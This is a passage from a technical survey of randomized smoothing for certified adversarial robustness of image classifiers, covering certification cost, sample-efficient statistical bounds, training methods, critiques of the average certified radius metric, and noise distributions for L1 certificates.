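On one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with ResNet-50. At those speeds, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. The 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers normally test on would take over 1,500 hours, or about two months, and *RRISE* gives the same figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours. This is why Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, and many later papers did the same.

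Using the classifier takes far less computation than certifying it, since PREDICT can run with 100 noisy copies of the input. CERTIFY's heavier computation matters most to someone who wants a radius for every input as it arrives, or who has to repeat the certification whenever the network changes.

### Using fewer copies

The simplest saving is to reduce n for every image. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, calculated what this does to the radius. By the central limit theorem, the observed share varies around p_A with standard deviation √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), which gives an expected radius of about

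$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(p_A-z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}}\right),$$

where z_α is 3.09 for α = 0.001. They found that one or two orders of magnitude fewer copies commonly shrank the radius by only about 20%, at the same confidence. The formula also tells a user when to stop, because letting n grow without limit shows how much radius more sampling could still add.

The approximation fails for unanimous votes. When p_A = 1, the square root is zero and the formula gives an infinite radius, although the radius certified from 1,000 copies can never exceed 2.46σ. The approximation is useful for planning how many copies to draw, but the certificate has to come from the Clopper-Pearson bound.

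The 20% is also an average over very different losses. When the number of copies drops from 100,000 to 1,000, the radius shrinks by 35% for a unanimous class, about 14% for a class with 99% of the vote, and nearly half for a class with 60%. For this reason, *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) chooses n separately for each input instead of cutting it uniformly. The procedure roughly estimates the vote from a small sample, then picks the number of copies expected to keep the loss of radius within a preset limit.

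This saved a modest amount of time. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed it at 6.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for ordinary CERTIFY on the same hardware, and at 110 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 124. Certified accuracy was about two to four percentage points lower for most radii.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

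Most robustness papers report only which images are certified at a fixed radius, which requires less information than CERTIFY provides. With σ = 1 and a radius of 0.5, for example, one only needs to decide whether p_A exceeds 69.1%. For an image with 95% of the vote, a few dozen noisy copies are enough, and the remaining tens of thousands are wasted. An image at 69.2% may still be undecided after 100,000 copies, and CERTIFY cannot test it again because it has already used up its whole failure probability.

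Checking the ordinary bound after every batch would not be valid, because each check has its own chance of error and these chances add up. In a 2022 paper mainly about ensembles that make the vote less variable, Horváth and colleagues dealt with this by allowing up to four attempts, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, and giving each a quarter of α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaced the fixed attempts with a confidence sequence. This gives an interval after every copy, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true share. The user can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, or continue indefinitely.

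Voráček's first construction computes a new interval only when the number of copies has doubled. The interval at 2ᵏ copies may fail with probability

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}=\alpha\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

These terms sum to α over all k, so the total chance of error stays within α however long the sampling goes on. Between doublings, the last interval remains valid and uses at least half the copies drawn so far. At 131,072 copies, where k = 17, the allowance is α/306. Allowing for early checks makes the interval at that point about one and a half times as wide as one computed only once with all of α.

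Doubling keeps this overhead small. If the procedure computed a new interval after every copy, it would have to divide α among far more intervals, and the squared width after t copies would scale as (log(1/α) + log t)/t. With doubling, log t becomes log log t, which barely grows. Voráček proved that no confidence sequence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the experiments, Voráček recomputed the interval each time the sample had grown by 10% and adjusted the allowance accordingly.

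The second construction uses betting. A hypothetical gambler tests each candidate value p for A's share by betting on every vote at odds that would be fair if p were correct. After t votes, H of them for A, the gambler stakes the fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on A and the rest against it. If p is the true share, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α. So once the money has grown a thousandfold, the procedure can discard p at α = 0.001. The stakes don't depend on p, so the same series of bets tests every candidate, and the values not discarded always form an interval. In the long run, this interval shrinks slightly more slowly than the doubling schedule's, but in practice it often needed fewer copies.

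Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image is certified at each L2 radius.

| Radius | Four fixed attempts | Spaced intervals | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

On a second network trained in the same way, betting used 17% to 47% fewer samples than the four fixed attempts, so the size of the gain depends on the network. All these averages are below 5,000 samples, compared with the usual 100,000. Lin and colleagues later timed the betting method at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 25 seconds per ImageNet image. Ordinary sampling took 9.8 and 124 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy.

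The savings apply to the yes-or-no question. Estimating the vote share itself still takes many copies. Narrowing it to an interval of width 0.01 took nearly 200,000 copies on average with Voráček's sequences, compared with about 770,000 with the four-attempt approach.

### Getting a larger radius from the same votes

The Clopper-Pearson bound is also slightly too cautious. A count of n votes has only n + 1 possible outcomes, so the bound can take only n + 1 values, the largest of which is α^(1/n). If the true share is above that value, the bound can never overestimate it, so the chance of error is zero even though α is allowed. These high shares are also the ones that give large radii.

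Voráček removed the waste by adding one more random number, W, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The new bound is the smallest p for which

$$P(\text{more than }k\text{ votes})+W\,P(\text{exactly }k\text{ votes})>\alpha .$$

When W = 1, this is the old bound, and any smaller W gives a higher bound. The chance of error is now exactly α for every possible share, and Voráček proved that no valid bound for votes of this kind is tighter. After a unanimous vote, the bound is (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, W = 0.5 raises the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, and W = 0.01 raises it to 4.07σ.

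So the typical gain is small, and the occasional large gain comes from W, which has nothing to do with the image. If W falls below α after a unanimous vote, the formula gives an infinite radius. This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns how often the whole procedure errs, not any single result. The user must draw W once and keep it, because redrawing it until the radius looks good voids the guarantee.

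The gains can be larger when the vote is scattered, because the full formula can then certify images on which CERTIFY abstains. To use the formula, Voráček bounded p_A from below and p_B from above, splitting α between them. On a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, argued that splitting α in two is an error because α has to cover a bound for every class. On ImageNet, that leaves only one millionth for each. To need fewer bounds, they use a small first sample to sort the classes into groups, since an upper bound on a group's total vote also bounds every class in it. The top class and the runner-up each get their own group, and the rest share one. If the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, some of its classes move into groups of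 their own. On ImageNet this typically left three to five groups instead of 1,000 classes. With 10,000 copies and a share near 50%, going from 1,000 bounds to four narrows the margin for error from about 2.4 percentage points to 1.7.

Their objection applies if the same votes also select the winner, because any of the thousand classes could then look like the winner by luck. It doesn't seem to apply when a separate sample has already picked the winner, as in CERTIFY. The true runner-up is then one particular class, and the highest count among the rivals is at least as high as that class's count. An upper bound computed from the highest count is therefore valid whenever the bound computed from the runner-up's own count is valid. Two bounds, each with half of α, are enough. This is essentially Voráček's argument.

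### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Other proposals try to avoid running the network thousands of times. In 2024 Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a second network to predict the vote counts, which is fast but has no formal guarantee. In April 2026 Lin and colleagues proposed Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which they presented as fast and formally sound.

Their method runs the network once, on the image without noise, and computes how a very small change in the input would affect the features, the numbers that feed the network's last layer. It then assumes that the features respond linearly to the noise, as they would to a very small change. Under that assumption, Gaussian noise on the image produces roughly Gaussian noise on the class scores. A further approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts these noisy scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities.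 The method draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, counts how often A has the highest probability, applies the Clopper-Pearson bound and uses the result as p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The samples take little compute because they don't involve the network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.4 seconds instead of 691. But because the samples don't involve the network, the Clopper-Pearson bound no longer applies to f's votes. It covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, and drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the result under that distribution.

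The certificate therefore depends on the network being nearly linear over the whole range of the noise. Lin and colleagues justify the linear step for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, many times any radius they certify. They prove a bound on the error of the later step, from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution, but it assumes that the scores vary little and contains an unspecified constant. The algorithm does not subtract either error from its estimate of p_A.

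The paper's own results show how large the error can be. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, which usually fail on noisy images, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 found that the correct class had more than half the vote on only 8.4% of test images. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported this for 85.4%. With 100,000 copies per image, sampling would have missed very few genuine majorities, so for roughly 77% of the images the supposed lower bound on p_A was probably above the true value. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% for sampling and 67.0% for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing.

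A linear model would produce this kind of result. Smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, so if the network were linear around each image, the smoothed network would be almost as accurate as the unsmoothed one. The high figures apply to this idealized network and are not certificates for the smoothed classifier, so comparing them with certified accuracies obtained by sampling is misleading.

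### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also sharply reduce the computation, but they acknowledge that they weaken the guarantee to do so. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the input once, runs the network and accepts the prediction if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold. A single pass cannot establish a vote share, so they set the threshold in advance by running the full sampling procedure on a calibration set of a few hundred unlabelled images.

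The calibration controls false approvals, in which the proxy approves an input even though an attack has changed the prediction. Suppose the user tolerates these on 5% of inputs. For each possible threshold, let F be the number of calibration images that the proxy would approve but full sampling did not certify. With m calibration images, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1+F}{m+1}\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

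The right-hand side accounts for an attacker who moves the input by up to r. For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, it is 2.7%. By the half-space argument, an attack of that size can raise a 2.7% chance of approval to at most 5%. Because of the bound's shape, the same limit holds for an average over many inputs.

The next table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at this radius and noise level. The first column counts every certified prediction, right or wrong. The full procedure used 50 passes to find the class and 1,950 to certify it.

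| Method | Images certified | Passes to certify | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, with full sampling if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 on average | 829 on average |

The proxy reduced the computation for certification alone by a factor of 1,950, but it still needs the 50 passes used to find the class, so computation for the whole process fell by a factor of about 39. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. The combined method certified more images than full sampling only because its count includes images the proxy wrongly approved.

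The proxy does worse at larger radii. At 0.5 it approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for full sampling, and at 0.75 the calibration prevented it from approving any. The combined method also saves less computation as the proxy rejects more images. At radius 0.5 it used an average of 1,512 passes.

The user gives up the guarantee for each individual input. CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for any image, however unusual. The proxy's 5% is a marginal guarantee, which means it holds on average over images, calibration sets and noise. The proxy can meet it while wrongly approving an easily attacked image most of the time, as long as such images are rare enough. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so the share among approved inputs can be higher. In the ImageNet test, the proxy approved some images that full sampling had not certified. These made up 2.29% of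 all images and about 4% of approvals, though some may still have been robust.

The average can hide large differences between classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 6% of all approvals lacked a full certificate, but for cats and deer the figure was 12%. Approvals without a full certificate were concentrated just above the threshold and were very rare among the highest scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for tasks that can tolerate a few errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve full sampling. The guarantee requires the original images to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it does not cover an attacker who can also choose which images to submit, for example only cats and deer.

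## From 2019: training classifiers to hold up under noise

Better sampling brings the certified radius closer to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but only a better base classifier can raise p_A. The theorem holds for any f, but an ordinary image classifier yields almost no certificates. At σ = 0.5, the length of the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image is almost always between 26.5 and 29. Cohen and colleagues concluded that noisy images and natural images hardly overlap, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on natural images to classify noisy ones correctly. The networks trained without noise that Lin and colleagues tested at this σ scored below the 10% that always guessing the same class would give.

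### Gaussian augmentation

The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and keep its label. Write F_y(x) for the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives to the correct class y. Training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{Gauss}}=E_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[-\log F_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

When the average loss on an image is low, the correct class gets a large share of the vote. The network can vote for a wrong class only when F_y is at most one half, which makes the loss at least log 2, or about 0.69. The share of wrong votes is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For example, an average loss of 0.07 guarantees the correct class about 90% of the vote.

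PixelDP's networks had been trained this way, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs the same way. They suspected that training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius would work better.

### SmoothAdv: attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Salman and colleagues turned their attack on the smoothed classifier into a training method, SmoothAdv. For each training image it draws m noise vectors δ₁, …, δ_m and searches for

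$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\;-\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_y(x'+\delta_i)\Big).$$

The search takes T gradient steps and uses the same m noise vectors at every step, which makes the search more stable. The network then trains on the noisy copies x̂ + δᵢ with the label y.

The certificate still comes from the vote at x, not at x̂, so the benefit is indirect. The attack moves the noise cloud towards points that f misclassifies, and many of those points also lie inside the cloud around x. Training f to classify them correctly raises p_A. Attacking f itself during training, as ordinary adversarial training does, gave noticeably smaller certified radii.

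On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. They picked the best of a large grid of models for each radius, which favours SmoothAdv over Cohen and colleagues' method, for which there were only a few models to compare. A larger ε raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25, but made almost no difference beyond radius 1.0.

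### MACER: putting the radius in the loss

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, dropped the attack and maximized the certified radius directly. A count of votes changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow, so they replaced the vote shares with average scores. Let q_y be the average score of the correct class over 16 noisy copies, and q_B that of its strongest rival. The loss is

$$-\log q_y+\frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\max\Big\{\gamma-\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_y)-\Phi^{-1}(q_B)\big),\,0\Big\},$$

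with the second term switched off for images that the averaged scores classify wrongly.

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards a larger radius up to a cap. Without the cap, training would be unstable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, from about 38 at 99% to about 300 at 99.9%. Zhai and colleagues set γ = 8, which puts the cap at 4σ, just above the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. Because the cap is so high, an image continues to affect training long after the network classifies it correctly. The second term does not apply to misclassified images.

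### Consistency regularization

In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), Jeong and Shin started from a simpler observation. If the network gives the same output on every noisy copy, p_A is 1, whatever the class. They kept the Gaussian loss and added λ times the term

$$L_{\text{con}}=E_\delta\Big[-\sum_c \bar F_c(x)\,\log F_c(x+\delta)\Big],\qquad \bar F(x)=E_\delta[F(x+\delta)].$$

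This term equals the average divergence of the individual outputs from their mean, plus the entropy of the mean. Minimizing it makes the outputs agree and concentrates their mean on one class. The entropy matters because when Jeong and Shin penalized only disagreement, strong regularization often pushed all the scores towards the same value, and the network lost its ability to tell classes apart.

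Two noisy copies per image were enough. The added loss term does not use the label, so a network can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer for every noisy copy. In tests on MNIST with λ = 40, the network often had the maximum certified radius on any input while its accuracy fell to chance.

Li and colleagues had tried a similar idea, stability training, which pulls the output on a noisy image towards the output on the clean one. Jeong and Shin found it no better than Gaussian augmentation. They attributed this to stability training also requiring f to perform well on clean images, even though smoothing only runs f on noisy ones.

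### SmoothMix and confidence-aware training

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, examined the votes at and around training images. On a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, the correct class had 66% of the vote on average at the original images, while the leading wrong class had 82% at adversarial points a distance of 5 away. Those points also have certified radii. Two balls certified for different classes cannot overlap, so a point confidently assigned to the wrong class limits the certified radius of a nearby image.

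SmoothMix follows the attack on the smoothed classifier for several steps without a fixed limit on distance, reaching a point x̃. It then trains on blends of the two images, with blended targets:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=(1-t)\,x+t\,\tilde x,\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=(1-t)\,\bar F(x)+t\,u,$$

where u gives every class the same score and t is random between 0 and ½. Confidence thus has to fade along the way from x to x̃, which pushes the boundary outwards. The blend never goes past halfway because x̃ sometimes still looks like the original class, and flat scores would then be the wrong lesson.

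*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) uses the network's confidence under noise to estimate, with little computation, how robust the classifier already is on each image. Its method, CAT-RS, applies different losses to easy and hard images, and searches near each noise sample for a more damaging one.

### Ensembles

Horváth and colleagues (2022) used several networks together as the base classifier f. Averaging their scores makes the output vary less from one noisy copy to the next. If one network's margin in a two-class problem (the correct class's score minus the other's) is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the correct class gets 84% of the vote and the radius is 1.00σ. Averaging ten such networks whose margins have a correlation of 0.5 cuts the standard deviation to 0.74, which raises the vote to 91% and the radius to 1.35σ.

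The same averaging hurts images that the networks usually get wrong. With a mean margin of −1, the correct class's share falls from 16% to 9%. Ten networks also take ten times the computation, both to train and to run on each noisy copy during certification.

### Accuracy and cost compared

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) evaluated six of these training methods with the same 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table gives each method's certified accuracy in percent at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 noisy copies per image.

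| Training method | Unaltered | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| Consistency | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |

Every later method scores three to eight points lower than the Gaussian baseline on unaltered images, roughly matches it at radius 0.25, and at least doubles its certified accuracy at radius 1.5. This baseline is stronger than the original one. Sun and colleagues trained it on four noisy copies of each image per step, and it certified 45.7% at radius 0.5, compared with the 42.8% that Jeong and Shin measured for the older models.

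Zhai and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-10 using a P100 graphics card and σ = 0.25, while Jeong and Shin used a TITAN X and σ = 0.5.

| Training method | Hours on the P100 | Hours on the TITAN X |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Consistency | not timed | 8.7 |
| MACER | 61.6 | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv | 82.9 | 23.1 |

SmoothAdv took 63 times as long as Gaussian training on one card and five times as long on the other, probably mostly because the settings differed. Each of the attack's T steps runs the network on all m noisy copies of an image, and so does the training step that follows, so each image takes (T + 1)m runs instead of one. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues tried settings that take from 3 to 88 runs. MACER's 61.6 hours include nearly three times as many passes through the training set as the other methods made. SmoothMix also attacks each image, so its training time grows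 in the same way. Consistency regularization gets most of the benefit in about twice the time of Gaussian training.

### Average certified radius

When one method is better at small radii and another at large ones, a table of certified accuracies does not name a winner. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a single number, the average certified radius, which counts a wrong answer as radius zero:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\big[g(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

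The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. By this measure, MACER beat SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. Jeong and Shin found that the MACER code used only 500 consecutive images for testing. On all 10,000 test images, the best SmoothAdv models scored higher than MACER at all three levels.

Average certified radius nevertheless became the standard measure. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods, published at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten claimed that their own model had the best results, and seven of those based the claim on average certified radius alone, even though their models were not better at every radius.

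The average certified radius can be higher for a classifier that gets most images wrong than for one that gets them all right. For example, with ten images, σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, one classifier might get all ten right with 75% of the vote. This certifies a radius of 0.66 for each, so its average is 0.66. A second classifier might get two images right with a unanimous vote and the other eight wrong, for an average of 2 × 3.81/10, or 0.76. Yet at radius 0.5 the second certifies only 20% of the images, while the first certifies all of them.

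The cause is again the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near 1. Raising an image's vote from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising another image's vote from zero to 76%. An image whose correct class has less than half the vote contributes zero, so small improvements on it don't count.

The ranking also depends on how many copies the tester draws. Sun and colleagues compared two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. A trivial classifier always answers with the same class, and the other gives the correct class 90% of the vote on every input. With 50 copies, the trivial classifier scores higher, at 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 copies, it scores lower, at 0.750 to 0.756. With 200, it scores higher again, at 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead with more copies.

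They also proved that a trivial classifier's average grows without limit as the number of copies increases. In practice this matters less when there are many classes. On CIFAR-10, where each class has a tenth of the test images, a trivial classifier with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies reaches 0.38, compared with 0.53 for Gaussian training.

### Did the training methods follow the metric?

None of the methods maximizes the average exactly, but Sun and colleagues found the bias in the trained networks. Compared with Gaussian training, the later methods left more test images with p_A near 1 and more with p_A near 0. The researchers also measured how strongly easy images (p_A above one half) and hard images (p_A below one half) influence the network's weights. With Gaussian training, an easy image had 0.45 times as much influence as a hard one. The ratio was 0.78 for consistency regularization, about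 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which had the highest average certified radius of the existing methods.

To test the explanation, they modified Gaussian training to favour easy images. Partway through training, they discarded images with a low p_A, then sampled the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius. If a short search found a nearby noise vector of the same length that fooled f, they used it in place of the original. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, they discarded 42% of the training set, yet the average certified radius reached 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. The method also had the highest average at the other two noise levels. On ImageNet, it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best existing method's gain over Gaussian training.

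Neglecting hard images did not always lower accuracy much. When discarding was used alone at σ = 0.5, it removed about a fifth of the training set, and accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 68.7% to 68.4%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% to 29.0%. The network would apparently not have learned most of the discarded images anyway. At σ = 1.0, accuracy on unaltered images fell more, from 51.5% to 46.8%. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on average but never learns certain faces.

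### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, for a fixed number of copies and failure probability. Applying this to their CIFAR-10 results gives the following percentages.

| Training method | Unaltered | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
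| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 |

On this measure, CAT-RS does better at every radius from 0.25 up and worse only on unaltered images. So the critique discredits the metric it criticizes more than the training methods. Someone who needs protection at radius 1.0 gets it for far more images than in 2019, and Sun and colleagues also say that the field has made progress.

When the number of copies may change, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with 100,000 copies per image. Anyone can then work out certified accuracy for a different number of copies without running the network. For example, with σ = 1, 100 copies and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.81. The network that Sun and colleagues trained reaches this on 31.6% of images, which is its expected certified accuracy. One network is better than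 another only if, for every p_A from 0.5 to 1, more of its images reach that value, and often neither of two networks meets this condition. Gaussian training has the most images above any p_A from 0.5 to about 0.65. At σ = 0.5, the recipe with the record average has the fewest images above any p_A below 0.75.

### Training work since 2025

In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) asked how well robustness on training images carries over to new ones. They studied a classifier that votes over random noise in both the input and the network's weights. Using PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of randomized classifiers on unseen data, they proved an error bound that holds even when an attacker moves each input within a certified radius. Both the bound and the radius depend on the spectral norm of each layer's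 weights, which is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector.

This gives a reason to keep spectral norms small while training on noise. Jin and colleagues do so by penalizing similarity between the weight vectors within a layer, which they estimate from correlations in the layer's output under Gaussian noise. They report larger certified radii with little extra training time. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can guide training but can't give a numerical value for a particular network.

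A base classifier can now be made to tolerate noise without retraining, by using a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy of the input before classifying it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) credit such methods with the best certified accuracy at small radii.

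## From 2019: noise for other norms and other kinds of change

Gaussian noise certifies exactly an L2 ball. At the end of their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues guessed that other noise distributions would give equally natural guarantees for other norms. Within about a year, this proved right for L1 and L0. Researchers also found that the noise could be deleting pixels, rotating an image by a random angle or flipping training labels, and that each choice certifies robustness to a different kind of change.

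### The general recipe

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, set out how to get a certificate from any noise that is added to the input. First choose the noise distribution. Then bound how much the probability of any event can grow when an attacker shifts that distribution. Let G(p, δ) be the largest probability that a set of points can have under the noise around x + δ if it has probability p under the noise around x. The points that f does not assign to the winning class A have probability 1 − p_A at x. The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its answer for every allowed change δ as long as

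$$G(1-p_A,\,\delta)<\tfrac12 .$$

As in the Gaussian proof, the worst set consists of the points where the noise around x + δ is densest relative to the noise around x. For Gaussian noise that set is a half-space, but for most distributions it has an awkward shape. Yang and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. One computes G numerically and stores the radii in a table, which works when the noise has the symmetry of a ball or a cube. The other asks only how fast a set can gain probability as the input starts to move. If s(p) is the fastest possible gain per unit of distance for a set with probability p, then raising the probability of a wrong answer from 1 − p_A to one half takes a distance of at least

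$$R=\int_{1-p_A}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{s(p)} .$$

For Gaussian noise, s(p) is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, and the integral gives the familiar radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This approach generalizes Salman and colleagues' proof, which was based on the slope of the vote.

The same rate explains which noise suits which norm. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over a flat shape of area 1. When the input moves a little, the shape moves with it, and its overlap with the original shrinks by the distance moved times the shape's width as seen from the direction of movement. An L1 attacker does the most damage by changing only one coordinate, which moves the shape along an axis. Seen along that axis, a square has width 1, a disc 1.13 and a square standing on its corner 1.41. The square therefore loses the least overlap, even though the L1 ball is a square standing on its corner.

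Yang and colleagues proved that the best shape for the noise is a cube against L1 attacks and a ball against L2 attacks. These shapes are Wulff crystals, which physicists have studied since 1901 as the shapes that minimize a crystal's surface energy. The theorem compares noise distributions of similar spread and covers only inputs whose vote is close to one half. For L-infinity, the best shape is a polytope too complicated to sample from, but a ball comes close to it in high dimension. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, also concluded that Gaussian noise is a suitable choice for L-infinity. However, other proofs from 2020 show that the L-infinity radii it can certify shrink as images grow.

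*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) introduced another general method. It uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the best-known example. The method calculates how far an attack can move the noise distribution by such a measure, then finds the worst vote among all distributions within that distance. This is a convex optimization problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The search also includes distributions that no attack could produce, which makes the certified radius smaller. Yang and colleagues found the radii too loose in practice for anything but Gaussian noise when the method uses only the vote.

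The method has not changed since. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still described smoothing as a bound on how much the average of a bounded function can change when an attack shifts the noise.

### L1: Laplace and uniform noise

PixelDP had already used Laplace noise against L1 changes. In 2019 Teng and colleagues found the exact certificate for it. With two classes and noise of scale b, it is

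$$R=b\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)} .$$

Uniform noise has a simpler certificate, and the proof needs only geometry. Add to each of the d input entries an independent random number between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube of side 2λ evenly, and the noisy copies of x + δ fill an identical cube shifted by δ. The share of the first cube that lies outside the second is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

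Inside the overlap the two clouds have the same density, so the votes there do not change. In the worst case f returned A everywhere in the part that the attack removes and returns another class everywhere in the part that it adds. The share for A therefore falls by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), and A keeps its majority as long as

$$\|\delta\|_1<R=2\lambda\Big(p_A-\tfrac12\Big).$$

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) published this bound as a warm-up example in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They called the radius inadequate because even a unanimous vote certifies no more than λ. The next table compares the L1 radii for two classes, in multiples of σ, when the noise distributions have the same standard deviation σ.

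| Winner's share of the vote | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 2.77 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 99.9% | 4.39 | 3.09 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise is poor for images with a nearly unanimous vote and best for images with a moderate one, as the theorem about cubes suggests. When Yang and colleagues trained networks at many noise levels and picked the best for each radius, the images with moderate votes had more effect on certified accuracy. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at L1 radius 1 was 40% with Laplace noise and 49% with uniform noise. At radius 4, it was 14% with Laplace noise and 25% with uniform noise. An L1 change of size 4 can switch four entries from black to full brightness, or move about a thousand entries by 1/255 each.

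Stability training, which had brought Jeong and Shin no gain for L2 certificates, raised the figures for uniform noise to 55% and 39%.

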